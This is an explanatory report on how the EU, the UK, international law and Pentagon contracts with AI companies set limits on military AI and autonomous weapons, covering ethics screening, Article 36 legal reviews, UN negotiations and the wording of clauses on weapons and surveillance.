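The Commission checks compliance before it signs a funding agreement. Companies applying for money first assess their own project. Turek reports that they must state which of a weapon's functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether its AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process. The Commission and independent experts then screen the proposals and look more closely at any that raise serious ethical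 issues. The Commission must reject any proposal it finds ethically unacceptable, and the funding agreement must set conditions for sensitive work.

ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and complains that the ethics checks lack transparency. The first criticism is only partly fair, since the experts do not have to accept what the applicants write, although they start from the applicants' description of their own product. The second is stronger, because three years after the regulation took effect, Turek was still asking the Fund's officials to explain how they apply the test of meaningful human control. Without that explanation, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the exclusion has ever stopped a project.

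The exclusion also applies only to the Fund's money, so a member state can develop the same weapon with its own budget. For a prototype, it may not lose much by doing so, because the Fund normally pays at most 20% of eligible costs, or 55% with every available bonus. The Fund does not pay for production, and the EU does not own the resulting weapon. The regulation's ownership rules require repayment if a company transfers the results to an outside country against the EU's security interests, but not if a later software change removes the operator from the decision.

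### The UK's JSP 936

The UK has rules that apply to the purchase itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, sets duties for the ministry's staff from the first research on an AI system until its disposal. It covers both weapons and digital systems, including a planning assistant built on a language model, which the US directive does not cover. JSP 936 exempts common office tools only where the risk from their output is low.

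JSP 936 bans no type of system. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and says it can probably deliver most concepts responsibly under meaningful human control. Project teams must still define where and how a system will operate, and constrain its behaviour. These constraints "may be geospatial, temporal, or functional". For the army's drone, they could be a permitted area, a time limit and a ban on arming without approval. The team must also show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside its approved conditions.

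Every use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The rating determines who can approve the project:

- **Minor or moderate:** the part of the ministry that runs the project, such as the army.
- **Major:** a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- **Severe or critical:** the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases.

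AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention. The ministry's AI policy unit must see a project if its risk is high enough to need an owner at the top of the department.

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness for capability ceilings. Suppose the drone's approval lock lowers its rating from major to moderate. The army can then approve the drone internally on the assumption that the lock works, although an outside reviewer would most want to check that assumption. A careful team could rate the drone both with and without the lock, and use the higher rating until trials show that the lock is dependable.

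The toolkit for assessing these risks is in a second part of JSP 936. It is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool that researchers developed with the ministry's science laboratory. Outsiders therefore know who has to approve a severe risk, but not the criteria for rating it as severe.

If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must stop using it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. This is stricter than NATO's governability principle, which requires only the ability to deactivate a system. But the ministry can act only if it knows about the problem. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm, and without such records it could miss evidence that it should stop using a system.

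### What British suppliers must prove

JSP 936 applies to suppliers through their contracts. The ministry's teams must require a supplier to show that it is competent to deliver the product, with a level of confidence that matches the intended use. A supplier that builds on someone else's software or data, as most AI developers do, must provide "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must also be assured and documented. The ministry has since published a handbook for AI practitioners, and the law firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers to treat it as an indication of the evidence the ministry will expect.

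The wording on access is weaker. Under JSP 936, contracts "should" consider access to a supplier's data and algorithms throughout a system's life, which makes it good practice rather than a compulsory duty (a "must"). This seems too weak for a military that wants to check its own limits, because without a right to examine an updated model, the ministry may have to accept the supplier's word that the limits still hold.

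The ministry also allows projects to depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. Its cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. The difficulty is partly technical. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military aircraft, warned that AI can create safety risks that are hard to quantify. It did not think it could yet prescribe solutions "without architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the rest of the aircraft, such as an interlock that works independently of the AI model. JSP 936 concludes that some uses of AI will be too hard to assure, and that the ministry must not adopt AI in those cases.

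### When allies buy the same system

Two allies might want to buy the same drone but disagree about its limits. One requires a person to approve every strike, while the other would let the drone choose its own targets inside a set area. If they develop it with help from the European Defence Fund, at least two countries must show that they intend to buy or use it in a coordinated way, and the countries involved must agree on common technical specifications before the Fund will pay for a prototype. They therefore have to discuss the difference early, but the regulation does not require them to adopt the stricter limit. A version with both modes might meet both countries' requirements and the Fund's.

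The simplest solution is to build the approval lock into every drone. The more permissive ally would then pay for a drone that does less than it wants, and might leave the project. The allies could instead buy identical aircraft with different software settings. They would have to test both configurations and retest each one after any update that affected it. The stricter ally would also need to know who can change the setting, since its drones would contain the other ally's autonomous mode. A password held by its own military would be weak protection if the supplier could override it remotely.

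Under the EU regulation, a national authority handles certification, and allies also carry out their own legal reviews. One country could therefore approve the drone while another refuses it or attaches conditions, even if they share the design.

The UK's rules are stricter for AI and data it receives than for AI it shares. When Britain uses AI or data from abroad, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer only "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the recipient will use it in line with that policy. Cole and Wilkinson report that an August 2026 agreement lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Under JSP 936, British officials must check that such data is acceptable, even though Ukraine collected it under its own rules and during a war.

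Allies with different limits may also take part in the same operation. A reconnaissance drone from the stricter country might find a vehicle and pass its location to an ally's drone, which then attacks without anyone approving the strike. Both drones have stayed within their national limits, yet the stricter country has contributed to an attack it would not have allowed its own drone to carry out. Locks on individual drones can't prevent this, so the allies would need an agreement on what each may do with the other's targeting data, and software that enforces it. In JSP 936, the ministry described how to achieve ethical and technical interoperability with its partners as "a live discussion".

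Suppliers from outside the EU may find it harder to impose their own limits. The regulation prohibits outside countries and companies from placing any control or restriction, even indirectly, on the results of projects that the Fund supports. The EU wrote this rule to protect its independence, but on a plain reading it could also stop a US developer that supplies a model for an EU-funded drone from requiring that the drone never select its own targets.

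## What does a legal review of a new weapon check, and when must it be repeated?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This is a treaty duty, unlike Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936, which are national policies that governments can rewrite at will. A weapon that is lawful only in some circumstances needs a limit that keeps its use to those circumstances, so a legal review can produce a capability ceiling.

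### Whom the duty binds, and when

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but far fewer seem to do the reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. The real number is probably higher, because the count is old and leaves out states that don't disclose their reviews. Even if it were three times as high, about two-thirds of the parties would still not be reviewing new weapons.

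The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The Pentagon does so under its own policy. The US government says it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, meaning a rule that binds all states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful weapons, but does not accept that Article 36 binds it.

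The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues that the duty also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "ensure respect" for those laws. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a check before a weapon enters service, but argues that it doesn't require one while a state is still studying the weapon, and that the check need only cover the laws of war. Article 36 covers every rule of international law that applies to the state, including human rights and environmental law.

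Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. If an army pays a university to explore a drone that hunts tanks, the review starts at that point. It can be brief while the drone is only an idea, but should become more thorough once development begins. If the army buys a finished drone instead, it must do its own review rather than rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or the exporting country. The UK reviews even equipment that another country's forces already use. The last check comes before the drone enters service, and it can be short if the earlier ones found no problems.

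### Software that finds targets

A weapon system includes the sensors and software that are critical to an attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland explained in a 2017 paper that a review of a missile must cover any targeting sensor built into the missile. Buchan would treat Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system, because spotting a rocket and shooting it down are parts of one continuous process.

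Article 36 also covers "means of warfare", which lawyers usually define as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan places two Israeli systems in this group. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets. On this view, both systems need a review even though people make the final decisions, while software for navigation or mapping terrain does not.

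By the same reasoning, a general-purpose AI model needs a review once a military uses it to find targets. It is hard to notice when that happens, since an army might buy the model to summarise maintenance records and start using it for targeting a year later. Buchan discusses a similar case, surveillance software built for the police, and concludes that the state must review the software as soon as it decides to use it in war.

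US policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so a model that suggests targets could go unreviewed. This gap may already matter, because US forces reportedly used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. Military lawyers can still advise on individual strikes, but that does not involve checking beforehand how often the model gets a target wrong.

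### The reviewer's questions

Once the reviewer has decided that Article 36 applies, they look for specific bans on the weapon. Treaties prohibit chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example, but countries have joined different treaties, so which bans apply can differ between them. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so for the tank-hunting drone the reviewer mostly checks the warhead at this step.

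The reviewer then applies the general rules. The weapon must not be of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what its military purpose can justify. It also must not be indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot aim it at a particular military target or cannot contain its effects. An ordinary anti-tank warhead would normally pass both tests.

Some lawyers would also test weapons against the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". This separate test might require reviewers to reject any machine that selects people to kill. Buchan rejects the test because states have not applied it in practice, and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. An Article 36 review also does not assess ethics, so it would not establish whether a weapon follows NATO's or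 the Pentagon's principles.

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and leave aside possible misuse. This is sensible for a rifle, which isn't unlawful just because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. It works less well for a drone with an unused autonomous mode. If the army states that an operator will approve every strike, its lawyers may review the drone on that basis and never examine how well it chooses targets by itself. If the army later switched on the autonomous mode, it would be using an unreviewed function in combat.

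### Judging how well a weapon chooses targets

Three rules of war depend heavily on the situation, and commanders usually apply them at the time of an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to reduce that harm. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can mostly leave these rules to the person who fires it. A drone that selects which tanks to attack does part of the job of distinguishing targets itself, so the lawyer has to judge in advance how well it will do this.

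The reviewer needs evidence of how reliably the drone recognises objects, as well as evidence that its software contains only lawful types of target. *Target Selection by Machines*, a post from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, explains that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack. The fact that rocket launchers are military targets does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van.

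A legal review can't rely on a single accuracy figure. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of tanks in trials and mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks. In a desert with 100 tanks and 10 tractors, it would pick 95 tanks and probably no tractors. On farmland with two tanks and 300 tractors, it would pick about two tanks and three tractors, so most of its targets would be civilian. With the same error rates, the drone could be acceptable in the desert and clearly unlawful on the farmland.

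The lawyer would want results broken down by terrain, weather, speed and type of target. The lawyer would also want trials against decoys, and records of the training data. A catalogue of combat scenarios from UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, could help in choosing the trials because it includes questions about legal compliance for each scenario. Deciding how many trials are enough is a statistical problem that a lawyer can't settle alone.

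Buchan gives several reasons why good trial results may mislead. Developers often can't explain why a neural network acts as it does, so a strong record in trials "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete, biased or synthetic, and the drone may then behave unpredictably in places unlike those it was trained on. If it keeps learning, its behaviour can change after the trials end. An enemy could also alter a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

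Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they need to understand the technology well enough to question engineers. They may also need to question the manufacturer. Article 36 binds the state but gives it no rights against a company, so a buyer should secure access to the supplier's test data in the contract.

Proportionality is harder to test, since it depends on how valuable a target is at that moment. In practice, the commander usually makes that judgment, and has to choose an area and a period in which an attack on any tank the drone finds would be acceptable. Limits on time and area therefore have a legal purpose as well as a technical one, because they keep the drone within the situation the commander assessed.

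### Approval with conditions

Under Australia's published guide to weapons reviews, a reviewer can find a weapon generally lawful, subject to listed "employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer should approve only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody inside.

Buchan's second example, an unmanned vehicle that has a machine gun and selects its own targets, is closer to the problems of AI. In trials it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when driving slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions for its use. For AI that technical experts can't adequately explain or predict, Buchan suggests stricter conditions, such as defensive use only, stable environments only,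 or direct human control at all times. If no condition would be adequate, the weapon can't be deployed.

The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Buchan quotes, notes that a reviewer can require either specific instructions or "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". For the armed vehicle, an instruction might forbid firing above 15 kilometres an hour, while a construction change might add an interlock that blocks the trigger above that speed. The interlock costs more, but it works even if a new commander has never read the instruction.

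The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews recommends that reviewers attach conditions to the approval and that the military write them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Article 36 does not specify how to communicate these conditions to commanders or suppliers.

The conditions set by a legal review may reach the supplier or the troops too late, or not at all. If the lawyers set the speed limit only at adoption, the supplier has no duty to build the interlock, and the army must either pay for a modification or rely on the manual. If the review is classified, the supplier may never learn of the condition and could send an update that undermines it. Units in the field may not know about it either. At a 2023 meeting that Australia convened in Sydney, several experts stressed that users and their legal advisers need to understand the conditions for which a weapon had been reviewed.

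Pressure for speed can also weaken a condition. UK Defence Journal describes a report on a British project that connects decision-makers to weapons across the armed forces. One of the project's principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The report objects that safeguards by their nature slow things down. This is true of conditions like the speed limit, which would be useless if it never slowed the vehicle. The principle is more defensible for the review itself, because lawyers who join a project early can save it from an expensive redesign.

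### When does a changed weapon count as new?

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define the word. Lawyers broadly agree that an important modification can make an old weapon new. They disagree about how important it has to be, and about whether reviews should continue even without a particular modification.

Buchan's test requires another review when a change is material. Software that defends a military's own network needs one if engineers modify it to pursue intruders into the attackers' networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. The UK set a lower threshold in 2016, promising a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), focuses on changes to how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

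None of these tests mentions retraining an AI model, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of how each would apply to a tank recogniser that engineers have retrained on new images.

| Source | What calls for another review | Does the retrained recogniser need one? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC guide (2006) | A change to a weapon's function, or any modification after an earlier review | Yes, read literally |
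| UK statement (2016) | Any change in use or capability | Yes, if it recognises targets differently |
| Australian guide (2024) | Reviews continue through an autonomous weapon's whole life | Yes, as part of the continuing review |
| Buchan | A material change | Only if the effect is material |
| GGE on LAWS | A significant impact on identifying, selecting or engaging targets, or on expected effects | Only if the effect is significant |

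Some retraining is easy to classify. If the new images teach the drone to attack trucks as well as tanks, it has a new class of target, and every test in the table would probably require a review. If engineers only add pictures of tanks in snow, the list of targets stays the same, but the error rates may change unintentionally. Lawyers can't tell whether the change is material until testers compare the old and new versions. A rule that depends on material change therefore requires some technical retesting first, even for updates that turn out to be harmless.

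It is even harder to decide when to repeat the review of a weapon that learns during operations, because nobody decides to modify it and the change has no clear date. Gradual updates raise a similar problem, since ten small changes might each be too minor to require a new review but together produce a very different weapon. This is the best argument for the continuous reviews that Australia and several scholars favour. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also proposes building legal checks into every stage of a system's life and applying them to software that supports targeting decisions.

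Buchan replies that Article 36 does not require continuous review, since the duty depends on a material change. That seems the better reading of the word "new", but it doesn't make continuous review a bad policy. A more practical objection is that most parties do not seem to review each weapon even once, and expert reviewers are scarce.

A cheaper approach would be to define the triggers when approving the weapon. The reviewer could require another review for any new type of target or environment, or if the rate of false identifications in regular tests rises above a stated figure. The supplier's contract could list the same triggers as events the supplier must report. The experts in Sydney supported part of this idea. They thought recording the conditions of an approval would help users tell whether a weapon needs a new review or only legal advice on its use.

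Buchan argues that a state must also review its weapons again when its international obligations change, even if the weapons themselves have not. The UK considers likely future rules when it reviews a weapon, since it makes little sense to spend years developing something that a treaty may soon ban.

### Secret, national and unenforced

States usually keep their reviews secret, and Article 36 does not require them to publish anything. Buchan reports that this secrecy has led to doubts about whether some states review weapons rigorously, or at all. A single official can lawfully carry out a review, and no international body checks the result.

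Governments reply that publishing a full review would reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. That is a fair reason to withhold test results, but it doesn't prevent a government from explaining its method. Some governments now explain theirs. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), officials presented their national practices at a third Australian-led meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices. These efforts help countries that want to start doing reviews, but they don't let an outsider check whether a particular drone was reviewed properly.

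National reviews of the same weapon can reach conflicting conclusions, partly because countries have different treaty obligations, but the reviews also protect buyers from sellers' exaggerated claims. A bigger problem is that the reviewers often work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

The lack of enforcement is the most serious criticism, given how few states are known to comply. A state remains responsible for unlawful attacks whether or not it reviewed the weapon, but that responsibility arises only after the harm the review was supposed to prevent. More useful pressure comes from national rules that make a review a condition of fielding, as Directive 3000.09 does for weapons that need senior approval.

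### What the UN talks have produced

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked the treaty's expert group to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

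The group's December 2025 draft came close to a general capability ceiling. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also recommends that states:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
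- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

A programme office could turn most of this into requirements. The limit on the number of attacks goes beyond the time and area limits in the US directive, and a swarm could enforce it with a simple counter. On legal reviews, the draft largely repeats Article 36 and adds the test for modifications. But it mostly says that states "should" take these steps, and it was never a final text.

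The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. According to the Washington Post's anonymous sources, as Yu relays them, US and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in the last 15 hours. They removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, which would have given weapons reviewers a standard to test against. They also removed a requirement for human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's open complaint that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

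On the last day, paragraph 37 of the text covered legal reviews. In an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, states for the record that it reads the paragraph to mean each state would conduct these reviews according to its existing obligations. If other states accept that reading, the paragraph creates no new duty for Türkiye or the United States.

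The report's description of an autonomous weapon could matter more. It covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. The group's chair explained that what a system was designed for is irrelevant. A drone like the Altius whose operator approves every strike could therefore be autonomous under the UN description but semi-autonomous under the US directive.

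The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system chooses. On that reading, a swarm selects its own targets if it loses track of its assigned tanks after they scatter and attacks any similar tank instead.

Under the broad wording, a sensor or analysis program could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data into one, as the lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The sensor or program might then need an Article 36 review, although Sari considers it unclear whether the group intended this. In a network where any sensor can pass a target to any weapon, the reviewers might not know in advance which combination to assess.

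Many states supported a treaty by the time the convention's review conference met in November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracked support for negotiations based on the group's work, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count halfway through the conference. ICRC (2026) also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

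The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the talks ran into the early hours of November 21. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the work will continue until 2028 and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding. Until then, an army that wants the December draft's limits on targets, area or learning has to write them into its own requirements and contracts.

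## How do recent US contracts for AI models word their limits?

The Pentagon's contracts for general-purpose AI models mostly restrict how the models are used rather than set capability ceilings. The passages made public so far forbid certain uses, and most define those uses by reference to US law or the Pentagon's own policies. None of the passages contains a list of targets, an operating area or a time limit.

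### From two exclusions to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes Anthropic's as an other transaction agreement, so its limits were whatever Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated. Anthropic's model, Claude, also reached classified networks inside software from the contractor Palantir. A separate commercial agreement between Anthropic and Palantir may govern that access.

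Accounts differ on how Anthropic excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Tillipman, Anthropic's position is that these two uses were never among the use cases in its Pentagon contracts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the contract expressly prohibited both. If a contract only lists permitted uses, the Pentagon can argue in a dispute that a new task falls under one of them. That argument is much harder to make if the contract bans the task by name.

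A news outlet obtained the paperwork for all four agreements through a lawsuit, but it doesn't settle the question because the government redacted much of it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes a passage that appears in all four about refining AI models for areas that include "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the documents cast some doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase alone is weak evidence, since an unarmed reconnaissance drone is also an autonomous system.

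On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The memo gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this second instruction as applying to the model itself, including any safeguards that make it refuse a lawful request.

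Anthropic was willing to loosen some of its terms but not to drop the two exclusions. One obstacle was the phrase "as appropriate". According to thezvi, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers saw as a loophole. If officials decided that an override was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might exploit it, the promise would not bind them. thezvi, relying partly on private sources, adds that the Pentagon was ready at the end to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If that is right, the talks failed more over surveillance than over weapons.

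The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused in late February, and Anthropic lost a court challenge to the designation in September, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours after Hegseth announced the designation on February 27. OpenAI and the Pentagon had negotiated for only a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed". On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had not yet formally signed it.

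Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks, and the Pentagon announced deals with other companies in May. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals the Pentagon made after its break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. The wording of the agreements with Google, xAI and the other companies is not public, so the comparison below covers only Anthropic and OpenAI.

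### The clauses side by side

Most of the published wording comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), in which the company quotes parts of its contract and explains how it reads them. The agreement first permits the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then sets out restrictions. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the published words.

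| Clause | What it forbids | What defines the limit | Words that narrow it | Would a later policy change alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fully autonomous weapons; mass domestic surveillance | The contract, in unpublished wording | Unknown | Probably not, if the contract defines its own terms |
| OpenAI, weapons | Directing autonomous weapons | Law, regulation and Pentagon policy | "independently"; "requires human control" | Probably; OpenAI disagrees |
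| OpenAI, high-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that need a person's approval | The same authorities | "require approval" | Probably; OpenAI disagrees |
| OpenAI, private information | Monitoring US persons' private information | The Constitution, surveillance statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives | "unconstrained"; "as consistent with these authorities" | Probably; OpenAI disagrees |
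| OpenAI, policing | Domestic law enforcement | The Posse Comitatus Act, which limits military policing, and other law | "except as permitted" | Only a change in the law would |
| OpenAI, March amendment | Domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with purchased data | "Applicable laws" and the department's stated understanding | "intentionally"; "deliberate" | Partly, since the sentence on purchased data is in the contract itself |

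Tillipman argues that wording limits this way gives the government the power to interpret them. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's clauses depend on laws and policies that Pentagon lawyers interpret and apply every day, some of which the Pentagon writes. If an officer and an OpenAI engineer disagree about whether a task is lawful, the officer's view prevails at that moment, and the company has to pursue its objection later through whatever dispute process the agreement contains. OpenAI hasn't said what kind of agreement it signed, so outsiders don't know what that process is.

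OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies cannot loosen its limits, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". Those words appear in the company's explanation but not in the clauses it has published. The published clauses give a date for only one policy, Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about verification and testing. The ban on directing autonomous weapons is in a different sentence, which refers to "Department policy" without a date. thezvi sees a case that the wording freezes the directive, but reports that almost all the legal opinions on the rest reject OpenAI's reading. Tillipman is more cautious, because the full agreement might contain a freeze that the published extracts omit.

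The Pentagon has at least two ways to change these policies. The update to Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in June could redefine what needs a person's approval. Hegseth's January memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 when it describes this power, but the directive is a department policy, not a statute. A supplier that wants to keep a policy from changing under its contract could attach the policy's text or, in every clause that relies on the policy, cite the version in force at signing.

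### What the weapons clause forbids

OpenAI's clause bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on such weapons, sets a standard of human judgment rather than human control.

Suppose an army wants a model running in a data centre to choose which tanks its drones attack. On the narrowest reading, the clause forbids this only if a rule explicitly requires human control. The directive does not, so unless another law or regulation does, the clause does not prohibit the army's plan.

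A more sensible reading is based on what the directive requires of a particular weapon. If the army fields the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator has to select the targets, and a commander generally can't switch it to autonomous operation without approval. That is close to requiring human control, so the clause would stop the model from taking over target selection. Once senior officials have approved the drone as an autonomous weapon, however, the directive lets it choose targets without an operator, so the clause no longer applies.

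Even if "judgment" and "control" mean the same thing, the directive lets commanders exercise their judgment before launch, so the clause forbids roughly what Pentagon policy already forbids. Its main effect is to let OpenAI treat a violation of that policy as a breach of contract.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further. A model that ranks 50 possible targets for an officer to approve is probably not directing anything independently, even if the officer approves all 50 in a few minutes. The published text does not specify how much a person has to do before the model no longer counts as acting independently.

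OpenAI describes its limit more broadly than the clause does. Its stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, with no exception for cases where policy allows it. The company is "confident that this cannot happen" because of the contract's wording, its own safeguards, its staff's involvement and its cloud-only deployment. It argues that powering a fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment, which means installing the model on the weapon.

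This argument works for a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio. It is weaker when the link works, because a model in a data centre could pick a target and send the coordinates to a drone that carries out the attack. thezvi reports that Anthropic considered the cloud-only condition unimportant, since such uses would run in the cloud anyway. thezvi also considers Directive 3000.09 "little practical barrier", which is too dismissive, because the directive requires realistic testing and, for many weapons, two rounds of senior approval. But the clause is much weaker than OpenAI's red line as a guarantee that the Pentagon will never use the company's models in this way.

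### Surveillance and the word "intentionally"

An agency can learn a great deal about Americans without intercepting their communications. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy information from data brokers, and that current law doesn't restrict analysing it with AI. A contract whose only limit is "all lawful purposes" would therefore allow such analysis. OpenAI's February wording did little to prevent it, because that wording banned only "unconstrained" monitoring and tied even that ban to existing law.

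The March amendment is stronger. Its first sentence provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the AI system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second records that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through commercially acquired personal information. On its face, the amendment forbids something the law permits.

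Tillipman doubts that the ban still prohibits much once its qualifiers are applied. The opening reference to applicable laws might merely support the ban, or it might limit the ban to what those laws already prohibit. The word "intentionally" could make compliance depend on how officials describe a task. For example, an analyst might ask the model to look for foreign agents in purchased phone location data. The answer may reveal the movements of several hundred Americans who visited the same building, even though the analyst wasn't looking for them. Tillipman proposes defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or requiring special handling when they occur.

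Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whose comments thezvi reproduces, tried to read the amendment as a hostile Pentagon lawyer would. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the amendment cites, uses "surveillance" in a technical sense that covers intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased data isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching somebody over time, so a single question about who was near a certain street on a certain day would be neither. The lawyer could also exploit the phrase "the Department understands", which is less direct than a plain prohibition.

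The argument about "surveillance" is the weakest of these, because the second sentence expressly includes purchased data and would have little purpose if analysing such data never counted as surveillance. The argument about one-off questions is harder to answer, because the published text doesn't define tracking or monitoring. Carson did not predict that the Pentagon would read the clause this way, and he considered the clause an improvement if both sides act in good faith.

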